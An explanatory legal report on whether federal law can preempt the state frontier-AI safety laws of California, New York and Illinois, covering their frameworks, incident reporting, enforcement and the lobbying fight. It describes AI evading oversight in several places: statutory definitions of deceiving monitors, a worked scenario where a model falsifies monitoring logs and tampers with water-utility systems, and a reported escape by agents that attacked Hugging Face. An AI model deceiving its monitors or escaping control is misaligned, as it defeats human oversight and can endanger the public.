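# Federal preemption of state AI laws and the legal risk to state frontier-model regulation in the United States

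## How can federal law override a state law, and what other grounds can strike one down?

Federal preemption is the displacement of state law by valid federal law. Federal and state governments can regulate the same business at the same time, and when their rules conflict, the Constitution gives priority to the federal one. Judges apply the doctrine to drug labels, airline fares, pension plans and car design, and it is now central to a dispute over artificial intelligence. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the largest AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The Trump administration, members of Congress and one AI company, Elon Musk's xAI, are trying by different legal routes to displace, narrow or strike down state AI laws. Some of these routes depend on preemption, and therefore on Congress, while others rest directly on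 the Constitution and need no act of Congress.

### The kinds of preemption

A state does not need federal permission to regulate a company. The Constitution gives Congress specific powers, and the power over interstate commerce matters most here. The states keep a general authority, called the police power, to govern for public health, safety and welfare. Building codes, medical licenses and most accident law come from it. According to LegiSource's *Federal Law as Law of the Land*, state laws are usually valid if no federal law bars them and they respect the rest of the Constitution.

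Federal law can override state law because the Supremacy Clause makes it "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it. In *Federal Preemption*, a primer for the Congressional Research Service (Congress's nonpartisan research office), Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) sort preemption cases by how Congress showed that it meant to displace state law.

Express preemption occurs when Congress states in a statute that federal law displaces state law. For example, the federal pesticide law bars states from imposing labeling requirements that add to or differ from the federal ones. On June 25, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 7 to 2 that this clause barred a claim that the maker of the weedkiller Roundup should have warned buyers about cancer. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved the label without such a warning, so the state could not require one (Hjelmaas, 2026, *SCOTUS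 Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*).

How much state law a preemption clause displaces depends heavily on its exact wording. A clause that displaces state laws "related to" a subject has a much broader effect than one that displaces them only where a federal rule is "covering" the subject. Under the railroad safety statute, which uses "covering", federal speed limits blocked a lawsuit over a train's speed, but a claim about inadequate warning devices at the same crossing went ahead. The word "requirements" normally includes duties created by judges, such as the duty not to be negligent, but the Court read "a law or regulation" in a boating statute to mean only enacted rules.

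Conflict preemption does not require a preemption clause in the federal law. It applies when a company cannot obey both the federal and the state law. The Supreme Court gave the example of a federal ban on selling avocados with more than 7% oil and a state ban on selling those with less than 8%. Together they would make it illegal to sell any avocado in that state. Conflict preemption also applies when a state law obstructs the purpose of a federal one. In 2000 the Court struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted state purchases from companies doing business with Burma, because Congress had passed sanctions and wanted the president to be free to adjust them.

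A state law that requires a company to publish a document will rarely make it impossible to comply with federal law too. The argument that such a law obstructs a federal purpose is more promising, but some justices trust it least because judges have to infer a purpose that the statute may never state. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch have called on the Court to abandon this argument, though Adkins and colleagues described that as a minority view in 2023.

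Field preemption displaces state law when federal regulation of a subject is so complete that it leaves states no room to regulate, even with rules that agree with the federal ones. The standard example is immigration. Federal law requires noncitizens to register and carry papers, and in 2012 the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona provision that made violating those requirements a state crime as well. Courts are reluctant to find field preemption, however. A long and detailed federal scheme is not enough by itself, and laws that apply to everyone, rather than specifically to AI companies or gas pipelines, are more likely to survive.

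Challengers may also face a presumption against preemption, which holds that judges should not read a federal statute to displace the states' traditional police powers unless Congress made that purpose "clear and manifest." The Supreme Court applies the presumption inconsistently and has decided many preemption cases without mentioning it. A 2016 decision suggested that it does not apply when the statute contains a preemption clause. Several federal appeals courts have followed that reading, including the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, but the Third Circuit still applies the presumption in areas that states have historically regulated.

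### Floor, ceiling, moratorium and savings clause

Suppose Congress requires a seat belt for the driver of every new car. If the rule is a federal floor, states may require more, so California can also demand an airbag. If it is a federal ceiling, no state may require more than the belt. Under a moratorium, Congress bars states from making or enforcing any rule on driver restraints for a set period, such as ten years, whether or not a federal belt rule exists. A savings clause lists the state laws that any of these measures leaves in force, for example the negligence law under which an injured driver sues the carmaker.

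The real car-safety statute mixes these. Where a federal standard exists, a state may set its own standard for the same feature only if the two are identical. Under a savings clause, meeting the federal standard does not exempt a carmaker from liability under common law, which judges make case by case.

In 2000, the Supreme Court held that this savings clause did not protect a lawsuit claiming that Honda had been negligent to sell a car without a driver's airbag. The Court agreed that the clause kept the suit outside the express preemption clause, but ruled for Honda because federal regulators had wanted carmakers to choose from a mix of restraints, and a verdict requiring airbags would have obstructed that plan. In 2011, the Court let a similar suit over rear seat belts proceed because it judged that the regulators had cared much less about preserving that particular choice. A savings clause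 can therefore fail to prevent conflict preemption if its drafters aim it only at the preemption clause. Courts have generally honored broader wording, under which "nothing in" a statute may displace the state laws it names.

A moratorium on state AI laws raises its own constitutional problem, because Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures. A preemption clause is valid only if it is best read as giving private parties a federal right or restricting them. The Airline Deregulation Act meets this test because the Supreme Court reads its ban on state fare rules as giving airlines a federal right to set their own fares. Supporters of a moratorium could claim the same kind of right for AI developers. Opponents could reasonably answer that the Court described the airlines' freedom as subject to federal constraints, and a bare moratorium would contain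 none. Congress has not enacted such a moratorium, so no court has had to decide the question.

### What preemption looks like under a dense federal statute

New York's December 2024 Climate Change Superfund Act would have made large fossil fuel companies pay $75 billion over 25 years toward the cost of adapting to climate change. Each company's share depended on worldwide emissions traceable to its fuel between 2000 and 2024. Twenty-two states and several business groups sued. On August 31, 2026, Chief Judge Brenda Sannes of the federal court for the Northern District of New York ruled that the Clean Air Act preempts the law.

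Dechert's *New York Climate Superfund Law Struck Down As Federally Preempted* (2026) sets out her reasoning. Federal common law had long governed pollution that crosses state lines, and the Clean Air Act then replaced those judge-made rules. A state could therefore act in this area only where the Act gave it permission, and she found no such permission. Ordinarily a challenger must show that Congress took power away from the state, but here New York had to show that Congress had given it the power to act.

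New York answered that it was only collecting compensation for past emissions, not regulating future ones. Judge Sannes thought a federal appeals court had already rejected that distinction in 2021, when New York City sued the oil companies. The state also argued that the supposedly comprehensive federal scheme was no longer doing much, because the EPA had withdrawn its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public in February 2026. Mondaq's *Federal Court Holds New York’s Climate Superfund Law Preempted By CAA* (2026) explains that the withdrawal did not matter because preemption depended on the statute Congress wrote, not on how the agency used it. The same logic could apply to AI. If Congress gave one agency exclusive charge of frontier models and the agency did nothing, the states might still be barred from regulating them.

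A second federal judge, in Manhattan, reached the same conclusion on September 23 in a suit by the federal government, and New York appealed both rulings on October 23, according to Legal 500's *New York Defendants To Appeal Decisions* (2026). Vermont law professor Patrick Parenteau argued in Mother Jones' *A federal judge just killed New York's $75 billion climate bill* (2026) that the 2021 decision did not bind Judge Sannes and that other courts have severely criticized it. The Supreme Court heard a related climate case from Boulder, Colorado, on October 5, and its decision could change the law both rulings rest on.

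Frontier AI has no federal statute comparable to the Clean Air Act. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation as of December 2, 2026. The main federal attempts to override state AI laws over the previous year were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, "none of them a statute," according to *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). The nearest candidate in the House, the FRONTIER Act, was still a bill under revision on December 1, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Challengers to a state law therefore have no express preemption clause to invoke and no federal regulatory scheme to support field preemption, and a conflict argument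 has to stretch an older, general statute to cover a subject Congress did not have in mind.

### Challenges that need no federal statute

The dormant Commerce Clause is a rule that courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce. It limits state laws that burden that commerce, even when Congress has not acted, and is strictest toward laws that favor local businesses over outsiders. Challengers often plead it alongside preemption. The New York climate plaintiffs did so, but Judge Sannes left the claim undecided because preemption had already settled the case, according to Mondaq's *U.S. District Court Strikes New York Climate Change Superfund Act* (2026). Challengers to the frontier-model laws would most naturally argue that one state is regulating models that companies build in another. Congress can remove this obstacle by authorizing states to do what the rule would otherwise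 forbid.

The First Amendment also protects a company from being forced to speak, so a developer could object that a state law requiring it to publish a safety plan compels speech. The outcome would depend largely on the level of scrutiny, meaning how strictly the court tests the law. Courts are more lenient toward compelled commercial speech, the information a business must publish about its products, than toward a forced opinion on a public controversy, and the parties will dispute which of the two a safety plan resembles. Congress cannot cure a First Amendment defect, and a federal statute with the same publication duty would face the same objection.

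### How a court blocks a law

A company that faces a credible threat of enforcement can challenge a state law in court without first breaking it. It usually sues the state attorney general, since the Constitution shields the state itself from most private suits. The federal government can sue a state directly. Mondaq's *Second Decision To Block New York Climate Change Superfund Act Issued* (2026) reports that the judge in the Manhattan climate case found the federal government had standing, the legal right to bring the suit, because of its authority under the Clean Air Act and over foreign affairs. Federal lawyers challenging a state AI law have no AI statute to cite for standing and would need another basis.

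Litigation is slow. The climate plaintiffs filed in February 2025 and won a year and a half later. A company that wants relief sooner asks for a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops enforcement while the case is decided. Under a 2008 Supreme Court decision, it must show four things:

- it is likely to win the case;
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
- the balance of hardships tips in its favor;
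- the order serves the public interest.

When the government is the defendant, courts treat the last two factors, the balance of hardships and the public interest, as one. In free-speech cases, a challenger who is likely to win on the law usually gets the injunction. The Ninth Circuit is somewhat more flexible, and serious doubts about a law can suffice there if the hardships tip sharply toward the challenger. The order is provisional, so a state can lose at this stage and still win at trial.

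How much a challenger gains by winning depends partly on how much of the law the court strikes down. A facial challenge attacks the law in general, while an as-applied challenge attacks one use of it. Outside free-speech cases, a facial challenger normally has to show that the law has no valid application. The climate rulings contain both sorts of holding. They found that the Clean Air Act preempted New York's whole scheme, but the finding that the scheme intruded on foreign affairs covered only foreign activity. A court can also strike down one invalid provision and leave the rest of the law in force.

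An injunction against a state law may also protect only the plaintiffs. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need for complete relief. That case concerned a presidential order, but the reasoning fits state laws too. If one AI developer wins an injunction, its competitors may still have to comply until they sue or an appeals court sets a precedent that covers them. A trade association can sometimes sue on behalf of its members, which is one reason such groups bring so many of these cases.

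### What a frontier model is

The state laws apply to frontier models, which they define by the amount of computation used in training. A foundation model is an AI system trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. It becomes a frontier model when its training takes more than 10^26 computing operations, each a simple calculation such as one multiplication. California's count includes later fine-tuning. A chip performing a thousand trillion operations per second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, and ten thousand such chips would need about four months.

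Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue, is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That threshold was meant to catch the next generation of models. It was about five times the outside estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4, then among the largest models, at roughly 2 × 10^25. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California lawmakers had already borrowed the threshold for a 2024 bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, objecting that smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous, and then signed a 2025 law with the same threshold. A failed Utah bill and the federal FRONTIER Act also use it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White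 House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

A computing threshold is practical because a developer knows its computing budget before training starts, whereas nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until it exists. The amount of computing also roughly tracks capability, and a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. But no measurement shows that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations. Training methods keep improving, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations can be more capable than one that crossed the threshold two years earlier.

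## What do the state frontier-model laws require of developers?

California, New York and Illinois based their frontier-model laws on the same template, so their requirements largely overlap. Each state requires safety plans, incident reports and a public description of every new model at release. None of the laws requires state approval before release.

The first of these laws was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, and which has been in force since January 2026. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on December 19, 2025, and amendments to it on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments replaced almost all of the original text. The December version applied to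 companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing and required a yearly independent audit, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops both provisions, follows California's wording closely, and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

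Illinois was the third state to enact a frontier-model law. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Its framework and audit duties start a year later.

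The frontier-model laws are separate from California's AB 2013, which covers training data, and Colorado's AI Act, which covers automated decisions about people. Utah's HB 286, which failed, had the same computing threshold as the frontier-model laws.

### Who and what the laws cover

All three states use thresholds of 10^26 computing operations and $500 million in annual revenue. The revenue figure includes affiliates but not minority investors, so a startup with $40 million in sales exceeds it if its parent company earns $1 billion. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes that buying an ordinary AI application does not make a business a developer. A company that lightly retrains somebody else's frontier model should also fall outside the California and New York laws, which define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, 10^26 operations. But the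 statutes add the original training run to the total, so a regulator could argue that the company is covered.

The duties concern catastrophic risk, which the three laws define in nearly identical words. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

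- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information already available elsewhere and lawful federal government activity. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

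The laws also define four kinds of critical safety incident, which developers must report:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output), and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results;
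- a frontier model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Developers do not have to report every serious incident. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the developer does not have to report the theft alone. If an AI agent breaks into another company's servers and does $200 million of damage without injuring anyone, its developer probably does not have to report that either, unless the agent also deceived the developer. Deception is the only kind of incident that a developer must report before anyone has come to harm.

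### Publishing a safety plan and following it

A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, which documents its procedures for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. The statutes require the framework to address ten subjects, including the capability levels the company treats as dangerous, the safeguards it applies at each level, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using its own models internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

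No state sets the danger levels or judges whether the safeguards are good enough. California and Illinois require a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each. A company breaks the law by failing to publish a framework or by failing to follow the one it published. For example, a developer violates state law if it promises to let an outside laboratory test whether each model could help someone make bioweapons and then skips the test, but not if it never made the promise. This gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague. A company can also withdraw a promise by publishing the change with a reason, although customers, journalists and its own staff will be able to see the change.

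The laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The system cards that AI companies already publish meet the requirement if they contain this information. Illinois requires the summaries to be machine-readable.

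Letting outsiders test a model or using it inside the company does not count as deploying it. However, large developers must confidentially send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer chooses any other schedule and informs the state, but in New York and Illinois the state must agree to it.

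The New York law covers smaller frontier developers too, although press accounts, including The Paypers (2026), describe it as applying to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Smaller developers must publish the basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements. But the main penalty clauses in all three statutes apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that ignored these duties would face no fine under those clauses.

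### Audits, registration and whistleblowers

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, a developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor, who gets access to unredacted documents, reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework and transparency duties. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

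The Illinois audit tests whether a company follows its framework, so a company that faithfully followed a weak one would pass. Still, Illinois will have an auditor checking every year, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely on the state noticing that a company has broken its commitments, or on an insider reporting it.

California addressed outside review of AI separately, in two bills signed in September 2026. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 proposed that the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would gain some legal protection in injury lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report auditor misconduct. California legislators often rewrite bills heavily before passing them, so the enacted terms may differ.

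New York and Illinois require large developers to register, but California does not. In either state, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The statement names the company, its offices in the state, its contacts and its main owners, including anyone with a stake of 5% or more if the company is private. Developers also pay a share of the cost of running the program. Neither statute gives the state a ground for refusing a complete and truthful filing, although the requirement resembles a license.

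New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower clause, which is its biggest omission, so employees there must rely on the state's general law. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Illinois adopted the same core protection and channel, and its bill also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act, according to the summary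 on LegiScan.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits January 1, 2028 |
| Covered developers | Over 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Same | Same |
| Framework | Large developers | Large developers, "in detail" | Large developers |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; risk summaries from large ones | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries |
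| Internal-use risk summaries | Every three months, or on the developer's schedule | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts |
| Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for safety staff; anonymous channel at large developers | No clause | Protection for safety staff; anonymous channel at large developers |
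| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, large developers |
| Registration | None | Large developers, every two years | Large developers, every year |
| Recipient of reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency; attorney general also receives incident reports |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; DIGIT for registration | Attorney general; the agency for registration |
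| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for failing to register | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for failing to register |

The fines are small for companies of this size, since a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of revenue for any company that qualifies as large. However, the statutes do not specify how to count violations, so a company that broke several promises in its framework could face several penalties.

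Lawyers disagree on how uniform the three state laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats them as an emerging common model, while Levi and colleagues count the Illinois law as an addition to a patchwork. *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, published by the New York Governor's Office in December 2025, quotes Governor Hochul calling the New York and California rules a "unified benchmark." The framework and transparency report requirements match closely, but the incident reporting deadlines differ.

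### One incident under three laws

Suppose a developer with offices in San Francisco, New York and Chicago uses an unreleased frontier model to write its own software. At 9:00 a.m. on Monday, January 4, 2027, its security staff discover that the model has been falsifying the logs they use to monitor it. The false entries concealed its search for weaknesses in the control systems of several water utilities. Nobody was running a test designed to provoke this behavior. The staff now have good reason to believe that a critical safety incident involving deception has occurred.

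New York gives the developer 72 hours, which end at 9:00 a.m. on Thursday, January 7. The clock starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The Department of Financial Services lists both triggers on its website, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The developer should count from whichever comes first. A company might argue that the word "or" lets it wait until its own investigation reaches a conclusion, but that reading would leave the reasonable-belief trigger without any effect.

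Illinois has only the reasonable-belief trigger. Its 72-hour deadline also falls at 9:00 a.m. on Thursday, and the developer must report to both the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general.

California requires the report within 15 days of "discovering" the incident, so it is due on Tuesday, January 19, under the usual method of leaving out the first day. The statute does not define discovery. If the investigation confirmed the incident only on Friday, January 8, the company could argue that the California clock started then. That argument would fail in Illinois, where the deadline depends on the facts the company knew on Monday.

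The 24-hour rule is the same in all three states. The 24 hours start when the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. If the staff learn at 3:00 p.m. on Wednesday that the model has changed the chemical settings at one of the utilities, they have until 3:00 p.m. on Thursday.

The developer must give this warning to whichever authority fits the danger, such as the police or a public-safety agency with jurisdiction, so one warning to the right agency may satisfy all three laws. In New York, the warning does not replace the 72-hour report, according to state guidance cited by Infobae. California's statute has the same structure and Illinois's contains nothing to the contrary, so the developer should expect to file reports in those states too.

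The sensible course is to file everywhere by Thursday morning and correct the details later. All three laws allow amended reports and exempt incident reports from public-records requests, so filing early has little downside.

### What each statute provides about federal law

California's law does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law." The clause has little effect, because the Supremacy Clause would produce the same result without it. The words "to the extent" make clear that if federal law preempted one duty, the others would remain in force. The operative sections of the New York and Illinois laws have no such clause and do not need one. California also bars its cities and counties from adding rules on frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk, and Illinois bars its cities and counties from adding rules on frontier models.

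Another clause in California's SB 53 could have more practical effect. The law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal agency and a frontier developer. Because the federal government buys AI services, it could in principle displace part of the law for a supplier by putting a conflicting term in the contract. The word "strictly" should limit this to terms that make it impossible to comply with both the contract and the law.

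Each state also lets a developer meet certain duties by complying with a federal standard. Suppose a federal agency published guidance, aimed at catastrophic risk, asking developers to report AI incidents within 48 hours, with a definition of an incident as broad as the states' own:

- In California, the Office of Emergency Services could designate the guidance as equivalent to or stricter than state law. A developer could then declare that it would follow the federal rule, and doing so would count as compliance with the state's incident-reporting section. Its duty to publish a framework would continue.
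- In New York, DIGIT could make the same designation for incident reports, but the developer would have to send the state a copy of each report when it sent the original to Washington.
- In Illinois, compliance with a designated federal standard can satisfy the whole Act. In exchange, the federal standard must also address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way and require independent audits. The 48-hour guidance would not qualify, so the developer would still have to report to Illinois.

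Developers can choose whether to substitute the federal standard, but one that opts in and then misses it has violated state law. Unusually, even nonbinding federal guidance can qualify. The states decide which federal standards count as equivalent, and they must withdraw that designation if the standard weakens. Under preemption, Congress would decide instead, and a federal ceiling would displace the state duties even if the federal rule was weaker. Under a federal floor, these clauses would save developers from filing twice.

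All three laws have severability clauses, so the rest of a law could stand if a court struck down one provision. The clauses appear in the texts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and LegiScan's summary of the Illinois bill lists one. If a court held that requiring companies to publish a framework violates the First Amendment, the duty to report incidents confidentially to the state could survive. Some provisions are hard to separate, though, because they depend on the framework. Without one, the penalty for violating it would have nothing to apply to, and Illinois's auditors would have much less to audit.

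The statutes differ most in their geographic reach. The RAISE Act covers only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State," so a model built in Texas is covered once New Yorkers can use it. In the incident above, the New York deadline applies only because staff in the New York office use the model. Illinois uses similar wording for its registration duty but has no general clause limiting its law's reach. SB 53 has no such wording, which leaves its reach to the courts. California courts ordinarily presume that a state statute does not govern conduct entirely outside the state.

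Each state frontier-model law adds to developers' other legal duties rather than replacing them. New York's duties are "cumulative" under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (Public.Law, 2026), so complying with the RAISE Act does not by itself protect a developer from a negligence suit.

### How New York is preparing to enforce its law

New York has announced the most detailed preparations. Its new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is part of the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. DIGIT's first full-time hire was Marc Gilman, deputy director for the RAISE Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ* reported that the state budgeted $10.4 million to carry out the law.

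DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, and large developers must register by January 1, 2027. The same day, Hochul opened a research center at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital. The center will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. That review could matter because, although the statute does not let DIGIT reject a framework, the attorney general can sue over one that omits a required subject.

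New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026, according to National Law Review. She brings the cases that carry fines of up to $3 million, while DIGIT can impose the smaller registration penalties after a hearing. The state has not explained how it would handle a company that refuses to register, and a spokesperson declined to give details to The Paypers or other outlets in November. The $1,000 daily penalty comes to $365,000 a year, too little to deter a large developer. The attorney general could argue that a missing disclosure statement is also a failure to transmit a required document, which carries the larger fines.

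DIGIT can also add to these duties without new legislation. The RAISE Act lets it consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as information about what a company did after an incident, or copies of each framework. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Hochul was considering a larger expansion that would mandate kill switches, which are emergency mechanisms for isolating or shutting down an out-of-control model. This would probably need a new statute, because a kill switch is a technical requirement and not a disclosure.

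## How costly are differing state rules, and who wants a single federal one?

The three frontier-model laws are mostly consistent, but a developer covered by all of them still has to report to three sets of officials, register in two states and hire an auditor for one. Technology companies and the White House want Congress to replace state AI rules with a single national rule. Many state officials from both parties oppose that, although some would accept a strong enough federal law. The dispute is about state AI laws in general, and most of the evidence about cost comes from laws unrelated to frontier models.

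### The case for one national rule

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, has made the most detailed case for federal preemption. It lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. In CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), chief economist Trevor Wagener argues that differing state laws slow the spread of AI because vendors spend time on state-specific features and contracts instead of improving their products. He also argues that these laws divide the national market into smaller state markets, which gives vendors less reason to invest, and that the risk of lawsuits in one state can raise insurance premiums or keep a product out of that state.

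CCIA president Matt Schruers told a panel on December 1, 2026, that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that he wanted a harmonized national approach, Keith reported. Federal minimum standards would not guarantee harmonized rules, since states could still go further. Schruers might also object to a strict national rule, since he warned in March 2026 that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

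The White House wants a single federal rule that imposes little burden. President Trump's December 2025 executive order calls for a "minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI" to preserve American dominance, as quoted in National Law Review. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that seeks a national standard in almost the same words.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also favor national standards, according to Reuters' *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress not to block* (2025). Americans for Prosperity's coalition letter, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), asked Congress to temporarily preempt certain AI-specific state laws while it develops a lasting framework. That would remove those laws before any federal rule existed, which is what state officials object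 to most.

### The case for state authority

On June 16, 2026, 203 state legislators wrote to Congress in a letter organized by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a technology policy nonprofit. They opposed the draft Great American AI Act, which would have preempted state laws on AI model development for three years. They objected that the draft would remove state protections without a federal framework to replace them, and predicted that the industry would use it in court to challenge laws that Congress had not meant to preempt.

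The letter's signers were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent from 42 states, according to Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). They make up only about 3% of the country's state legislators, so the letter is better evidence of bipartisan opposition than of opposition by most legislators.

The 26 attorneys general who wrote to Congress in September 2026 asked for more federal regulation and no preemption. They represent 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa. They cited the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out after escaping a test environment. According to Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026), they want:

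- federal oversight of safety testing;
- government-led incident response with public findings;
- safety decisions by experienced leaders free of profit pressure;
- international cooperation to pace AI development;
- a ban on preempting state laws, and authority for state officials to enforce the federal ones.

Thirty-six attorneys general signed an earlier letter against preemption in November 2025, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG, 2025). The later letter asked for much more, so the drop in signers does not show that support for state authority has weakened.

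The privacy group EPIC is more flexible. Its director, Alan Butler, told the December panel that Congress should identify the strongest state protections and match them. Ordinary conflict preemption could then resolve any direct clash between federal and state law. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, goes further in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*. He would accept preemption by a robust federal law that state attorneys general could enforce, although Colorado also signed the September letter.

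Some opponents in Congress also objected mainly to preempting state laws without a federal replacement. Senator Marsha Blackburn co-sponsored a compromise that would have shortened a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to five years, then turned against it. She said Congress first had to pass federal protections such as the Kids Online Safety Act (Center for American Progress, 2025). On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. In *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, Hung (2026) calls the vote a clear rejection but sees continuing pressure to centralize authority.

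Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, thought full preemption was probably unnecessary for now. They suggested that Congress start with national security while states experimented with transparency rules.

### The $600 billion estimate

Wagener's paper claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which he calculates in three steps:

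1. He takes a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. That is about $660 billion in that year.
2. He spreads the gain evenly, adding 0.15% of GDP each year. AI then adds $47 billion to GDP in 2026 and $272 billion in 2030.
3. He multiplies each year's gain by 17.3%, the average share of GDP that the federal government collects, and adds up the ten years.

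Wagener's arithmetic is correct, but he credits preemption with all of the growth from AI. He labels the path that includes AI's gains as GDP with preemption and compares it with the Congressional Budget Office's baseline, as if AI would add nothing to GDP for ten years if states kept their laws. Yet he himself claims only that "most" of the benefits would arrive too late to count.

Penn Wharton's forecast does not depend on preemption either. Its researchers combined the automation potential of 784 occupations with how quickly earlier technologies such as the web and cloud computing spread, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

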